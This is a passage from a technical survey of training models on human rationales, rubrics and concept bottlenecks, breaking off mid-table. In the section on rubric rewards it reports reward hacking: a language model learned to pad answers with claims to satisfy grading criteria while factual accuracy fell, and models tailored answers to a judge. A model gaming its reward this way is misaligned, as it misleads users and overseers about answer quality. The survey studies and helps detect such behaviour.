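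In a linear model, w·x − w·v is the total weight of the words that disappear from the review. Suppose the annotator highlights "the romance was enchanting". The words "the" and "was" almost certainly occur elsewhere in the review, so only "romance" and "enchanting" disappear. Apart from a scaling for the review's length, the constraint requires those two words to have a combined weight of at least μ, but it does not fix how that weight is divided between them. If negative reviews mention romance just as often, most of the weight will go to "enchanting".

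With 1,600 training reviews, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. The difference was statistically significant, but the test set had only 200 reviews, so the gain was about seven more correct answers. The test reviews came from the same website as the training reviews, so the experiment did not measure robustness to distribution shift.

In a timing test with four people, marking a review as well as labelling it took three of them 1.6 to 2.4 times as long as labelling alone, and the fourth 4.5 times as long. If marking doubles the time, 800 marked reviews take as long as 1,600 unmarked ones. Training on the 800 marked reviews gave 89.3% accuracy, against 88.5% for the 1,600 unmarked ones. The difference is less than two test reviews, so marking was at least as good a use of time as labelling more reviews. Labelling all 800 but marking only half of them gave 89.2%, and would take three-quarters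 of the time. For the annotator who took 4.5 times as long, labelling more reviews might have been better.

Deleting the highlighted phrases from the training reviews lowered accuracy, so the highlights covered much of the useful evidence. But training on the highlighted phrases alone lowered accuracy even more. The contrast method has the advantage of not limiting what the classifier learns from unmarked words. This suited the instructions, which did not require annotators to mark everything.

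Annotators also differ in what they mark and why. In four cases, one annotator marked a phrase as a reason to call a review favourable and another marked part of the same phrase as a reason to call it unfavourable. One of these phrases began "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together".

Zaidan and Eisner (2008), in *Modeling Annotators*, treat the marks as noisy clues to the weights the annotator is implicitly using. Apart from a term that discourages extreme values, training maximises the product over all reviews of

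p(y | x, θ) · p(r | x, y, θ, φ)

where r is the set of marks, θ the classifier's weights and φ a description of the annotator's habits. If someone tends to mark everything up to the next comma, φ can account for the unimportant words in the phrase, and θ need not give them any weight. This improved accuracy for each annotator tested, and made better use of the marks than the contrast examples did. It is an attempt to recover a tacit heuristic from its traces, and it allows for the annotator's style.

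### Adding the marks to a neural network's loss

Neural networks often use rationales in two stages. An *extractor* selects words from the text, and a *predictor* then labels the text from the selected words alone. Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, give the usual loss for training both together:

ℓ(y, ŷ) + (λ/n) · Σᵢ ℓ(αᵢ, α̂ᵢ)

Here ℓ is the ordinary classification loss, y the correct label, ŷ the prediction and n the number of words. The value αᵢ is 1 if the annotator marked word i and 0 otherwise, α̂ᵢ is the extractor's estimate of αᵢ, and λ sets how much weight the marks get. When there are no marks, a penalty on the number of selected words replaces the second term.

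Unlike the contrast examples, this loss treats every unmarked word as irrelevant. If annotators stop once they have marked enough to support their label, the extractor learns to discard good evidence.

Much of the later research uses *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), which put seven datasets into a common format. In one of them, MultiRC, the model reads a passage and decides whether a proposed answer to a question about it is right. In FEVER, it decides whether a Wikipedia text supports or refutes a claim, and in e-SNLI, whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In *Why do you think that?*, Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020) used two of these datasets to train a model that chooses a single sentence and answers from it.

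| Accuracy or F1 (%), without marks → with marks | MultiRC | FEVER | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeYoung and colleagues | 64.8 → 65.5 | 71.8 → 71.9 | 90.3 → 91.7 |
| Glockner and colleagues | 66.8 → 69.1 | 90.1 → 90.7 | not tested |
| Carton and colleagues | 67.2 → 67.0 | 88.3 → 90.7 | 88.9 → 87.8 |

Most of these changes are small. Carton and colleagues also trained BERT, a language model pretrained on a large amount of text, in the ordinary way, using the whole input and no marks. It scored 68.1% on MultiRC, 90.2% on FEVER and 89.7% on e-SNLI, so training on marks mostly brought the two-stage models to about the level of a model trained without them.

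The marks had a much larger effect on which text the models selected than on their accuracy. In Glockner and colleagues' experiments, the F1 score for choosing the marked sentences rose from 79.7 to 91.9 on FEVER and from 21.4 to 46.1 on MultiRC. The 2.3-point gain in accuracy on MultiRC is uncertain, because the results without marks varied by 3.8 points across only three runs.

DeYoung and colleagues propose two measures of faithfulness for text. *Comprehensiveness* is the fall in the model's confidence when the selected words are deleted, and *sufficiency* is the fall when only those words remain. If confidence drops from 0.90 to 0.30 after the deletion, and is 0.85 with the selected words alone, comprehensiveness is 0.60 and sufficiency is 0.05. A faithful selection should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. As with the clothing images, plausibility and faithfulness did not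 always go together, and the clearest example comes from texts that doctors had marked.

### Doctors reading clinical trials

Lehman, Barzilay and colleagues hired 16 doctors to write, answer and check questions about 2,419 articles reporting clinical trials for *Inferring Which Medical Treatments Work from Reports of Clinical Trials* (2019). Each of the 10,137 questions names a treatment, an alternative and an outcome. The model has to predict whether, according to the article, the treatment significantly increased the outcome, significantly decreased it or made no significant difference. The doctors also marked the passage that gives the answer. *Evidence Inference 2.0* (2020) extended the collection to 12,616 questions.

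The doctors used their expertise to understand technical prose, because they were asked what an article reports, not whether the treatment works. Even so, three doctors in a pilot agreed only moderately, scoring 0.58 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The score rose to 0.84 after they received individual feedback and reconsidered the same questions.

The network in this study uses *attention*, a set of weights that determines how much each word contributes to the network's summary of the article. Lehman and colleagues first trained these weights to match the doctors' marks, then trained the whole network on the answers. F1 rose from 0.505 to 0.520 when the attention took the question into account, but fell from 0.508 to 0.505 when it did not. A network that received the marked passages directly reached 0.739. So the passages were very useful, but the network did not learn to find them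 reliably.

One reason is that the model lost what it had learned from the marks. Its attention matched them best at the end of the first stage, and the match fell sharply once training on the answers began. Even with the first stage, less than 14% of the attention fell on the marked words. Keeping the attention weights fixed after that stage also performed poorly.

The questions also contained a shortcut. A network given only the question scored 0.472, probably because some kinds of treatment usually produce significant results. The best network, which was also given a 4,200-word article, scored only about five points higher.

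DeYoung and colleagues trained networks on the same collection. In one network, the attention agreed far better with the doctors' marks than random scores did (0.506 against 0.014, where 1 is perfect). But deleting the words with the most attention left the network's confidence almost unchanged, with a comprehensiveness of −0.002. A doctor would probably have approved of the highlighted words, although the prediction hardly depended on them.

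The marks helped more when they determined which text the predictor received. In another experiment, DeYoung and colleagues trained one BERT model to find the marked sentences and a second to answer from the sentence it found. This pair reached 0.708, close to the score for supplying the passage directly, while a similar pair of older networks reached 0.471. Much of the gain therefore came from BERT. The experiment has no BERT version trained without marks for comparison, because the articles were too long for the model to process whole.

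### Some marks are worth more than others

Carton and colleagues tested whether a model could use the marks by taking a BERT model trained on the full MultiRC texts and giving it only the marked words. Its accuracy rose from 68% to 74%, so an extractor that reproduced the marks perfectly would have raised accuracy by about six points.

Small errors in selecting the marked words removed much of the advantage over using the full text. Dropping about 40% of the marked words at random eliminated it, while adding the same number of unmarked words did much less damage. The usual loss nonetheless penalizes missing a marked word and including an unmarked one equally. A typical MultiRC text has 336 words, of which annotators marked 52. An extractor that selected nothing would therefore classify about 85% of the words correctly but give the predictor no input.

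Whole rationales also differ in value. For 26% of the MultiRC rationales, the model gave the wrong answer when it saw only the marked words, though it would have answered about a quarter of these correctly from the full text. This can happen when an annotator leaves out important evidence. In a FEVER example, the claim is that the company Legendary Entertainment belongs to Warner Bros., and the annotator did not mark the most useful sentence for refuting it, which says that the company belongs to the Wanda Group.

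In e-SNLI, the position of the marks can reveal the label, whatever the marked words mean. Annotators who judged two sentences to be neither consistent nor contradictory were allowed to mark words only in the second sentence, while those who saw a contradiction had to mark words in both. A model trained on the marked words alone can learn to predict the label from where the marks are. This probably explains why such a model reached nearly 100% accuracy, so we can learn little from the score about the value of the annotators' reasons.

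Carton and colleagues tried several changes to the loss and the model. The best version on MultiRC selected whole sentences and penalised missing a marked word more heavily than including an unmarked one. It also labelled words as important or unimportant instead of hiding the unimportant ones. Its accuracy was 71.2%, compared with 68.1% for ordinary BERT. On FEVER, the best version gained 1.3 points, and on e-SNLI the gain of 0.4 was not significant. These were the best of 72 versions (36 for e-SNLI), so the gains look somewhat larger than they are. However, in a regression over all the MultiRC versions, each of the three changes was associated with a gain of 1.2 to 1.7 points, so the improvement on MultiRC was not just a result of picking the best version.

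A fourth change, *selective supervision*, ignores any rationale during training from which the predictor cannot get the right answer. This should have helped if bad rationales were the main problem, but it made no real difference on MultiRC (71.0% instead of 71.2%) and lowered accuracy from 91.5% to 90.6% on FEVER and from 90.1% to 88.8% on e-SNLI. The extractor also became worse at finding the useful rationales, possibly because it had fewer examples to learn from.

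Labelling words instead of hiding them also has a drawback, because the predictor can again read the whole text and can use a shortcut in the unmarked part. The most accurate version therefore lacks the guarantee that made the two-stage design attractive, which is that the predictor relies only on the marked words.

### A planted sentence

The two-stage design should protect a model against misleading text, because the extractor can leave that text out. Chen, He and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* by adding a sentence to each test example that resembled the question or claim but did not change the correct answer. For the claim that Jennifer Lopez was married, they added "Jason Bourne was unmarried."

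| Accuracy (%), original text → with planted sentence | FEVER | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|
| Reads everything, no marks | 90.7 → 77.9 | 70.7 → 63.0 |
| Reads everything, marks as auxiliary target | 91.9 → 77.1 | 71.5 → 64.0 |
| Selects sentences first, no marks | 87.8 → 82.6 | 65.4 → 63.6 |
| Selects sentences first, trained on marks | 90.2 → 81.4 | 68.7 → 63.7 |

Selecting sentences first made the models more robust. Training the extractor on human marks improved accuracy on the original texts, but on MultiRC the planted misleading sentence erased that gain, and on FEVER it left the model trained on marks slightly behind the one trained without them.

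Training the extractor on MultiRC marks raised its F1 for finding the sentences people had marked from 15.8 to 36.1. But it also raised the rate at which the extractor selected the planted sentence from 35.8% to 58.7%. People tend to mark sentences that share words with the question, and the planted sentence shares them too. The extractor may have learned to use these shared words as a shortcut for predicting what annotators would mark.

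Chen and colleagues then inserted two random Wikipedia sentences into each training text and trained the extractor to reject them. On FEVER, the model trained on marks scored 86.1% under attack, up from 81.4%. It selected the right evidence without the planted sentence in 63.5% of cases, up from 11.3%. The random sentences were unrelated to the claims, and nobody had to mark them. As with the grey patches on digits, training the model to ignore part of its input made it more robust.

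These attacks are harsher than most changes to a model's input in ordinary use. When Chen and colleagues inserted random words or unrelated Wikipedia sentences at test time, the models lost only one or two points, whether or not they had been trained on annotators' marks.

### Reviews from other websites

A more ordinary distribution shift is a change in where the text comes from. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2024) trained a language model to classify short extracts from film reviews, then tested it on longer film reviews and on reviews from Yelp and Amazon. Adding a loss that pushed attention in the model's top layer towards words in a rationale raised average F1 slightly, from 94.4 to 95.1 on Yelp and from 83.9 to 84.1 on Amazon. Part of the benefit came from fewer of the 15 training runs producing a model that did badly on the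 new reviews.

Earlier researchers had explained such gains by the model relying more on the words people consider important. The attribution maps give little support for this. Agreement between the top-layer attention and the rationales rose from 35.6 to 78.6 on a scale of 100, as expected, because the loss directly rewarded it. Among the maps that the loss did not directly train, agreement went from 50.7 to 50.6 on one based on gradients, rose from 59.0 to 64.5 on another, and barely changed on the rest.

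Ferreira and colleagues then enforced the rationales more strictly by requiring the explanation loss to come close to the lowest value they could reach and using a map that combined attention from all the model's layers. This time agreement improved on every map, including the gradient map, where it reached 67.6. But F1 fell to 92.4 on Yelp and 81.4 on Amazon, both below the results without rationales. Across their models, agreement with the rationales did not predict how well a model would do on reviews from elsewhere.

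The rationales may be part of the reason, because a program, not an annotator, chose the words used for training. A careful reader's marks might have done less harm. The experiments also covered only favourable and unfavourable reviews. They still suggest that a small gain on new data can come from something other than greater reliance on the marked words, as the experiments with deliberately wrong image regions showed.

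### Expert answers and grading criteria for language models

For a large language model that writes whole answers, experts can provide example answers to imitate or criteria for grading. The main medical example is HealthBench, which pairs 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it.

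Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used criteria of this kind to train a language model with 7 billion parameters. The model writes 16 answers to each question, a second language model acts as judge and scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. In the simplest version, the reward is

Σⱼ wⱼcⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼ

where cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it does not, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. An essential point has a weight of 1.0, an important one 0.7, an optional one 0.3 and the avoidance of a common mistake 0.9. With one criterion of each kind, an answer that covers all three points but makes the mistake gets 2.0/2.9, or 0.69. In another version, which did better overall, the judge reads all the criteria and gives a single mark from 1 to 10.

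Gunjal and colleagues trained models on about 3,500 of the HealthBench conversations and tested them on another 1,000.

| What the model learned from | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Expert answers, by imitation | 20.4 |
| A judge's overall mark | 23.9 |
| A judge's mark after comparison with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Machine-written criteria, no reference answer | 32.0 |
| Physicians' criteria | 34.8 |
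| Machine-written criteria based on reference answers | 35.9 |

Models trained to imitate expert answers did worst. Those answers responded to health questions and did not explain how an expert reached a conclusion, so the result is weak evidence about training on expert-written reasoning. HealthBench also favours models trained on criteria, because it grades answers against physicians' criteria. That cannot fully explain the result, since in a separate experiment training on criteria improved accuracy on multiple-choice science questions by up to 7% relative to training on a judge's overall mark.

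Machine-written criteria were as good as the physicians' when the program was given a reference answer, and about four points worse when it was not. This suggests that experts can supply good answers and leave the criteria to a program. Experts can highlight a phrase or write a good answer without stating why it is good, but to write criteria they must be able to put their knowledge into words.

Like marks on a text, the criteria cover only what someone thought to include. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that improved on the criteria but did worse when judges compared whole answers without them. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports a case in which a judge using the criteria preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without them preferred the original model on 78.4%. The trained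 model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

This happened because 90.2% of the total weight rewarded the presence of particular statements. One criterion, for instance, rewarded answers for mentioning how blood plasma volume changes in pregnancy. The model learned to write longer answers with more claims, which satisfied more of these criteria without making the claims more accurate. Rewarding good statements did little to discourage bad ones, much as rewarding a network for attending to the right region of a picture did not stop it from using the wrong one.

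The judge can also misapply a sound criterion. According to *MetaRubric* (2026), judges sometimes give high scores to empty assurances and generic safety advice when the required content is missing. To prevent this, it gives credit only for content that is present and supported, and revises the criteria during training in response to the model's errors. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out criteria at random. To detect models that have learned to tailor their answers to the judge, it grades each answer again with a stronger judge from a different model family and looks for a gap between the scores.

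Even a perfect judge would not restrict the evidence that the model uses, because the reward depends only on the question and the answer. Suppose a criterion says that a breathless patient with asthma and pneumonia should go to hospital. The model gets the same credit whether it responded to the breathlessness, to the word "asthma" or to some habit of phrasing in the training questions. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) does mention criteria for mathematics that penalise faulty steps behind a correct answer, but they apply to the steps the model writes down, which may not be the ones its answer depends on. A better test would be to delete the mention of breathlessness from the question, much as Zaidan and colleagues changed the reviews, and check whether the advice changes.

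## Bird species and knee grades: forcing predictions through named concepts

An expert can show a model where the evidence is by outlining part of an image or highlighting a phrase, but the model can still use anything in the marked part. A concept bottleneck makes the model predict the label only from its scores for concepts that experts have named, such as bone spurs. In principle, a hospital's X-ray settings could then affect the prediction only by changing those scores.

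### Predicting the concepts, then the label

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write such a model as f(g(x)). Here x is the image, g turns it into k concept scores, and f turns the scores into a prediction. Training needs images with both the true concepts c and the label y, but the finished model needs only the image. Koh and colleagues compare three ways of training it:

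- *Independent* training fits g by minimising Σ L_C(g(x), c), and fits f by minimising Σ L_Y(f(c), y). L_C and L_Y measure the error in the concepts and in the label, so f learns from the true concepts.
- *Sequential* training fits g in the same way, then fits f to g's output by minimising Σ L_Y(f(g(x)), y).
- *Joint* training fits both at once by minimising Σ [L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ·L_C(g(x), c)], where λ sets how closely the scores must match the true concepts.

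One task was to grade arthritis from 0 to 3 on 36,369 knee X-rays. Each of the ten concepts was a sign of arthritis at a particular place in the knee: narrowing of the joint space, bone spurs or hardened bone. Radiologists use these signs to assign the grade, so the concepts nearly define the label.

The main attraction of this design is that an expert can correct it while using it. Suppose, with invented weights and only two concepts, that f computes

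grade = 0.9 · narrowing + 0.6 · bone spur.

For one X-ray, g gives a score of 1 for narrowing and 2 for bone spur, so the grade is 0.9 + 1.2 = 2.1. A radiologist sees that the supposed spur is an artefact and changes its score from 2 to 0, which lowers the grade to 0.9 without any retraining. If bone spurs were only an auxiliary target, this correction would have no effect, because the grade would not depend on the spur score.

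Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing the model's scores with the values recorded in the dataset. Correcting two concepts per X-ray reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. When they corrected all ten concepts, independent training gave the best results because f had learned from true values. The models were trained to predict radiologists' grades, which leave out some causes of knee pain.

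### The cost in accuracy

The other task was to identify 200 species in 11,788 bird photographs, using 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The crowdworkers who marked the attributes often disagreed, so Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the attributes marked in most photographs of that species.

| | Knee grade, root mean square error | Bird species, share wrong |
|---|---|---|
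| Standard network | 0.441 | 0.175 |
| Concepts as an auxiliary target | 0.425 | 0.162 |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 0.199 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 0.243 |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 0.240 |

For knee grading, the bottleneck slightly reduced the error, and the sequential model needed only a quarter of the X-rays to do about as well as the standard network. For bird identification, the bottleneck raised the error by 2.4 percentage points with joint training and by more than 6 with the other two methods.

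The second row of the table suggests that much of the benefit on knees came from the concept labels rather than the bottleneck. Using the concepts as an auxiliary target achieved about two-thirds of the improvement on knees and gave the lowest error on birds. If accuracy on familiar images is the only goal, there is little reason to force the prediction through the concepts.

Koh and colleagues dropped eight knee concepts, including cysts and worn-away bone, because they were absent from at least 95% of the training X-rays and made the grades less accurate. A bottleneck without them cannot use even an obvious cyst as evidence. Radiologists had recorded most of the knee concepts only for people who reached the standard X-ray threshold for arthritis in at least one knee at some visit. Koh and colleagues followed earlier researchers and entered zero for everyone else, so a zero can mean that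 nobody recorded the value, as with the heart rates in the pneumonia file.

### Birds on swapped backgrounds

To test robustness, Koh and colleagues cut out each bird and pasted it onto a new background. They gave each species its own kind of background in training, then shuffled the pairings for the test. A black-billed cuckoo, for example, might appear on forest paths in training and in coffee shops in the test. The standard network misclassified 62.7% of the test birds. The joint and independent bottlenecks each misclassified 48.2%, and the sequential one 49.6%.

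Koh and colleagues attribute the difference to the concepts that species share. A standard network can learn that a forest path in the background means a cuckoo, a simple rule that is always right in training. But suppose a network has to predict black wings, and 40 of the 200 species have them. To do this from the background, it would have to learn 40 different places, when it could learn one colour instead.

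This makes the shortcut harder to learn but does not remove it. In the training images, the background still determines every concept, because it reveals the species and the species fixes the attributes. In the test, g got about 7% of the attributes wrong, or roughly eight per bird, compared with about 3% on ordinary photographs. With an error of 48%, the model is also far from robust.

Other evidence suggests that g partly works by recognising the species and then predicting that species' usual attributes. In *CBM-Bench*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) tested six concept models on artificial pictures of birds with one attribute swapped for another. The models detected the new attribute in only 28 to 34% of cases, below chance, although most of them identified about 95% of attributes correctly on ordinary photographs. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu,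 Ashman and colleagues (2021) found that attribution maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird and that maps for "leg colour" missed the leg. They note that the maps themselves may be unreliable, so the altered pictures are better evidence.

Koh and colleagues did not report how the auxiliary-target network performed on the swapped backgrounds, so we cannot tell how much of the 14-point gain came from the bottleneck and how much came from simply learning the attributes.

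"Concept Bottleneck Models" warns that an arbitrary set of concepts need not make a model more robust. If the list of bird attributes had included "lives near water", for example, the model would probably have learned to predict that attribute from the background. The background would then still have influenced the species prediction through that attribute.

### Why a few concepts can save data

Koh and colleagues also work out how much a bottleneck can help in a simple linear model. The input has d numbers, from which k concepts follow with noise of variance σ_C². The label follows from the concepts with noise of variance σ_Y². They compare the excess errors of the two methods, meaning the squared error beyond that of the best possible predictor. With plenty of training data,

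(excess error, independent bottleneck) / (excess error, standard model) ≤ (kσ_Y²/d + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²).

With k = 10, d = 1,000, σ_Y² = 1 and σ_C² = 0.1, the right-hand side is (0.01 + 0.1)/1.1 = 0.10, so the bottleneck has at most a tenth of the standard model's excess error. The standard model estimates 1,000 weights from labels with a noise variance of 1.1, which adds about 1,100/n to its squared error for n training examples. Learning the concepts, which have little noise, adds about 100/n to the bottleneck's error, and learning ten weights from the noisy labels adds at most 10/n.

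The advantage shrinks if the concepts are noisy. With σ_C² = 1, the bound rises to 0.505. The comparison also slightly favors the bottleneck, because it gets n examples for each of its two steps. If the standard model had 2n examples, the bound of 0.10 would become 0.20.

The most important assumption is that once the concepts are known, the input contains nothing else useful for the prediction. If the concepts leave out information and this adds 0.05 to the squared error, the bottleneck model keeps that error however much data it has. The standard model overtakes it when 990/n falls below 0.05, at about 20,000 examples. The two-feature calculation had the same tradeoff, where banning a feature added b² to the error and removed 1/n.

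The knee concepts nearly satisfy the assumption. When Margeloiu and colleagues predicted the grade from the true values of all ten concepts, without the image, the error was only 0.16. So most of a full model's 0.42 error probably comes from predicting the concepts from the X-ray.

In another task, the concepts determine the answer by definition. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) trained models to check completed Sudoku boards, which are valid if each of 27 rows, columns and blocks contains every digit once. The models had to pass difficult boards to a person to reach 99% accuracy on the rest. A standard network could handle only 2.6% of the boards itself, while a concept bottleneck that predicted the 27 conditions could handle 79.8%. When the researchers made the handwriting hard to read, the bottleneck's share fell to 58.8%. Even a 1% error rate on each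 condition leaves 24% of boards with at least one mistake, if the errors are independent.

### Information hidden in the scores

A concept bottleneck constrains the model only if the scores mean what their names suggest. *Leakage* is information about the label that passes through the concept layer beyond what the concepts mean. It can happen because a score is a continuous number, while the concept usually has only a few values.

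Suppose bone spur is the only concept, and two knees both have a true score of 1, but one has grade 1 and the other grade 3. A model that outputs the true score for both must predict the same grade for both, and its best prediction is 2, with a squared error of 1 for each knee. A jointly trained model can do better by outputting 0.9 for the milder knee and 1.1 for the worse one. With λ = 1, this adds a concept error of only 0.01 per knee, and f can map the two scores to grades 1 and 3. The concept scores are still excellent by ordinary standards, but the small differences between them now encode the grade.

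Margeloiu and colleagues tested this by training knee models with only one concept at a time. They compared each model with a predictor that was given the concept's true value but no image.

| Root mean square error in knee grade | One concept, range over the ten | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept values only | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

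A joint model with a single concept did almost as well as one with all ten. The lowest single-concept error was 0.44, for a concept whose true value predicted the grade with an error of 0.80. Whatever the concept was, its score was evidently passing information about the grade to f. Independent and sequential training gave errors much closer to those from the true values, and Margeloiu and colleagues suggest that only independent training may work as intended.

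However, separate training does not fully prevent leakage. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to give each handwritten digit two scores, one for whether it was a 4 and one for whether it was a 5, using a dataset with no 4s or 5s. They then froze this network and trained a second one to tell odd digits from even ones using only those scores. The true answer to both questions was always "no", so accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%. The scores still varied with how much each digit looked like a 4 or a 5, and the second network could use that variation.

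Leakage gets worse when concepts are missing. In an artificial task from Mahinpei and colleagues, the model had to predict whether at least two of three hidden numbers were positive, but it had concepts for only two of them. A predictor given the true values of those two concepts had an AUC of 0.875, while a jointly trained bottleneck reached 0.999, so the bottleneck's two concept scores must have carried information about the third number.

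Alshami and colleagues measure leakage for one concept at a time as

max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y))

where ĉ is the model's score, c the true concept and y the label. I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and H(y) is the total uncertainty about the label. For odd and even digits in equal numbers, H(y) is 1 bit. The true concepts carry no information about the label, while an accuracy of 69% requires at least 0.11 bits. Applied to the two scores together, the measure would therefore be at least 0.11.

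*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a simpler check. It shuffles the concept labels among the training images and retrains the model. The shuffled concepts carry no information about the image or its label, so if the model still predicts the label well, the information must have leaked.

An obvious remedy is to round each score to "present" or "absent" before f receives it. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this as an ad hoc limit on information. In Alshami and colleagues' tests, models with rounded concepts showed almost no leakage, but the loss of accuracy depended on the dataset. On birds, the rounded models matched an ordinary network at about 73% accuracy. On PartImageNet, which has photographs of 158 classes described by only 40 kinds of part, they scored 9 to 10%, compared with 71% for the original bottleneck and 77% for an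 ordinary network.

On PartImageNet, even a predictor given the true concepts reached only about 12%, so rounding did not cause the low score. The original bottleneck must have used information beyond which parts were present to reach 71%. Its concept scores were still 99% accurate, so high concept accuracy is not evidence that the constraint is working.

Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, instead penalise the information that the concept layer carries about the image. On birds, this raised the accuracy of a jointly trained bottleneck from 70.8% to 72.7%, although some models did slightly worse on photographs of other animals. They also report less leakage, but their objective still rewards concepts for predicting the label, so when the penalty is weak the model can gain by leaking information that helps it do so.

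### Missing concepts and the case for leakage

The PartImageNet result can be read as an argument for leakage, since few people would use a model that is right 10% of the time. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that real lists of concepts are almost always incomplete, so a model that uses only the listed concepts loses accuracy. A model that leaks can still explain part of its prediction and accept corrections.

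Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage *benign* if the extra information covers what the listed concepts leave out, and the information about each listed concept stays in the part of the model that a user changes when correcting that concept. To encourage this, training adds the loss the model would have if all its concept scores were replaced with the true values.

The main experiment used a bird dataset with only 22 attributes. A leaky model, with 500 extra numbers in its concept layer that had no names or labels, reached 73.3% accuracy. An independent bottleneck without them reached 47.6%. Both predicted the named concepts about equally well. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five inputs with the largest weights in each model. On average, 4.3 of the five matched, although the leaky model had 522 inputs. Without the extra loss, the average was only 2.0.

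This is good evidence that a leaky model can still use the named concepts sensibly, but it does not show that the other 500 numbers contain acceptable evidence. Nothing in the training prevents them from encoding the background. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that shortcuts are a legitimate worry but treats them as a general problem of neural networks and does not try to address the worry, although anyone who adopted the bottleneck to keep shortcuts out needs an answer to it.

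In Koh and colleagues' bird experiments, joint training had an error about four points lower than independent training on ordinary photographs, but the two had the same error when the backgrounds changed. Whatever extra information the joint model was using seems to have stopped helping. This is only suggestive, because the two comparisons used different images.

Skirzyński and colleagues tested this more directly with pictures of two types of fictional robot. They knew the true rule for telling the types apart, which depended partly on whether the feet were pointed or flat. A bottleneck model with the right concepts was 84.5% accurate, compared with 88% for a standard network. Correcting every concept the bottleneck model got wrong raised its accuracy to 92.0%.

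They then replaced the foot concept with the six specific kinds of foot in the training pictures, as annotators might have done. The test pictures added four new kinds, which appeared on 40% of the robots. Even with every concept corrected, the bottleneck reached only 85.7% accuracy, because no correction could record that a new kind of foot was pointed. It correctly classified 77% of the robots with new feet and 92% of the others.

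Three other designs let extra information from the image reach the prediction, which could in principle have made up for the missing concept, but none of them beat the standard network after corrections. In one design, the extra information included the shape of the new feet, but this was encoded differently from the shape of familiar feet, so a predictor trained on familiar feet could not use it reliably. Leaked information can thus make up for a missing concept on familiar images but fail to do so when the images change.

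### When a correction makes things worse

Leakage also interferes with corrections. In the example with two knees, a radiologist might confirm the bone spur by entering exactly 1. That replaces the 0.9 or 1.1, and both predicted grades go back to 2, so entering the right value makes the prediction worse.

Skirzyński and colleagues found this effect in models whose concept labels came from an image-recognition model instead of people. Replacing all the scores with the recorded labels lowered one bottleneck's accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%. Rounding each model's own scores to yes or no lowered accuracy by a similar amount. The rounding did not change the yes-or-no answer for any concept, so the models must have been relying on the exact scores.

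*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) proves that the two conditions for benign leakage do not prevent this, even when one holds exactly and the other very nearly holds. For example, suppose the label is the same as a single yes-or-no concept, and g gets the concept wrong in 10% of images. An extra, unnamed number records when g is wrong, and f learns to reverse the concept in those cases, so the model is always right. If a user then corrects every wrong concept but leaves the extra number unchanged, f reverses the corrected values, and the error rate rises from 0 to 10%.

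Users are also unlikely to check dozens of concepts, so the effect of correcting a few matters more in practice than the effect of correcting all of them. Verghese and colleagues trained bird models on 80 different sets of 50 attributes, then corrected the attributes one by one in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's extra loss, correcting all 50 attributes helped on average, but in 91.2% of the orders the model was at some point worse than with no corrections.

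They therefore added a penalty for each correction that increases the loss:

max(0, loss after correcting one more concept − loss before)

Training averages this over randomly chosen concepts and stages of correction. The share of orders with a harmful stage fell to 51.4%, and task accuracy stayed at about 78%. The percentages exaggerate the problem because they count even tiny increases in loss. With Espinosa Zarlenga's loss alone, the largest increase during correction averaged 0.0054, and the new penalty reduced it to 0.0004. For most bird photographs, a few corrections would probably have made little difference either way.

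An expert can also make corrections less useful by constraining f. In the robot experiment, knees counted against one of the types, but g detected them no better than chance. Skirzyński and colleagues imagined a practitioner who forbade a negative weight for knees, which set the weight to zero. Accuracy without corrections improved because the model stopped using a useless score. But knees were the concept that most often needed correcting, so having an expert correct everything now added only 1 to 2 points of accuracy, compared with about 8 before.

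Skirzyński and colleagues simulated an expert who was right about each concept 80% of the time. When this expert corrected the most useful uncertain concept, the model's accuracy rose from 84.5% to 88.6%. When the expert went through all the uncertain concepts, accuracy was only 86.0%.

### Do named concepts help people decide?

In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested concept bottlenecks with 705 paid online participants. One group judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, using concepts such as time pressure and requests for a reply. The other distinguished two species of sparrow by features such as a striped chest. Each participant judged ten items with one of four kinds of help. The models used six concepts and were right on eight of the ten items.

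| Participants' correct answers (%) | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 76 | 73 |
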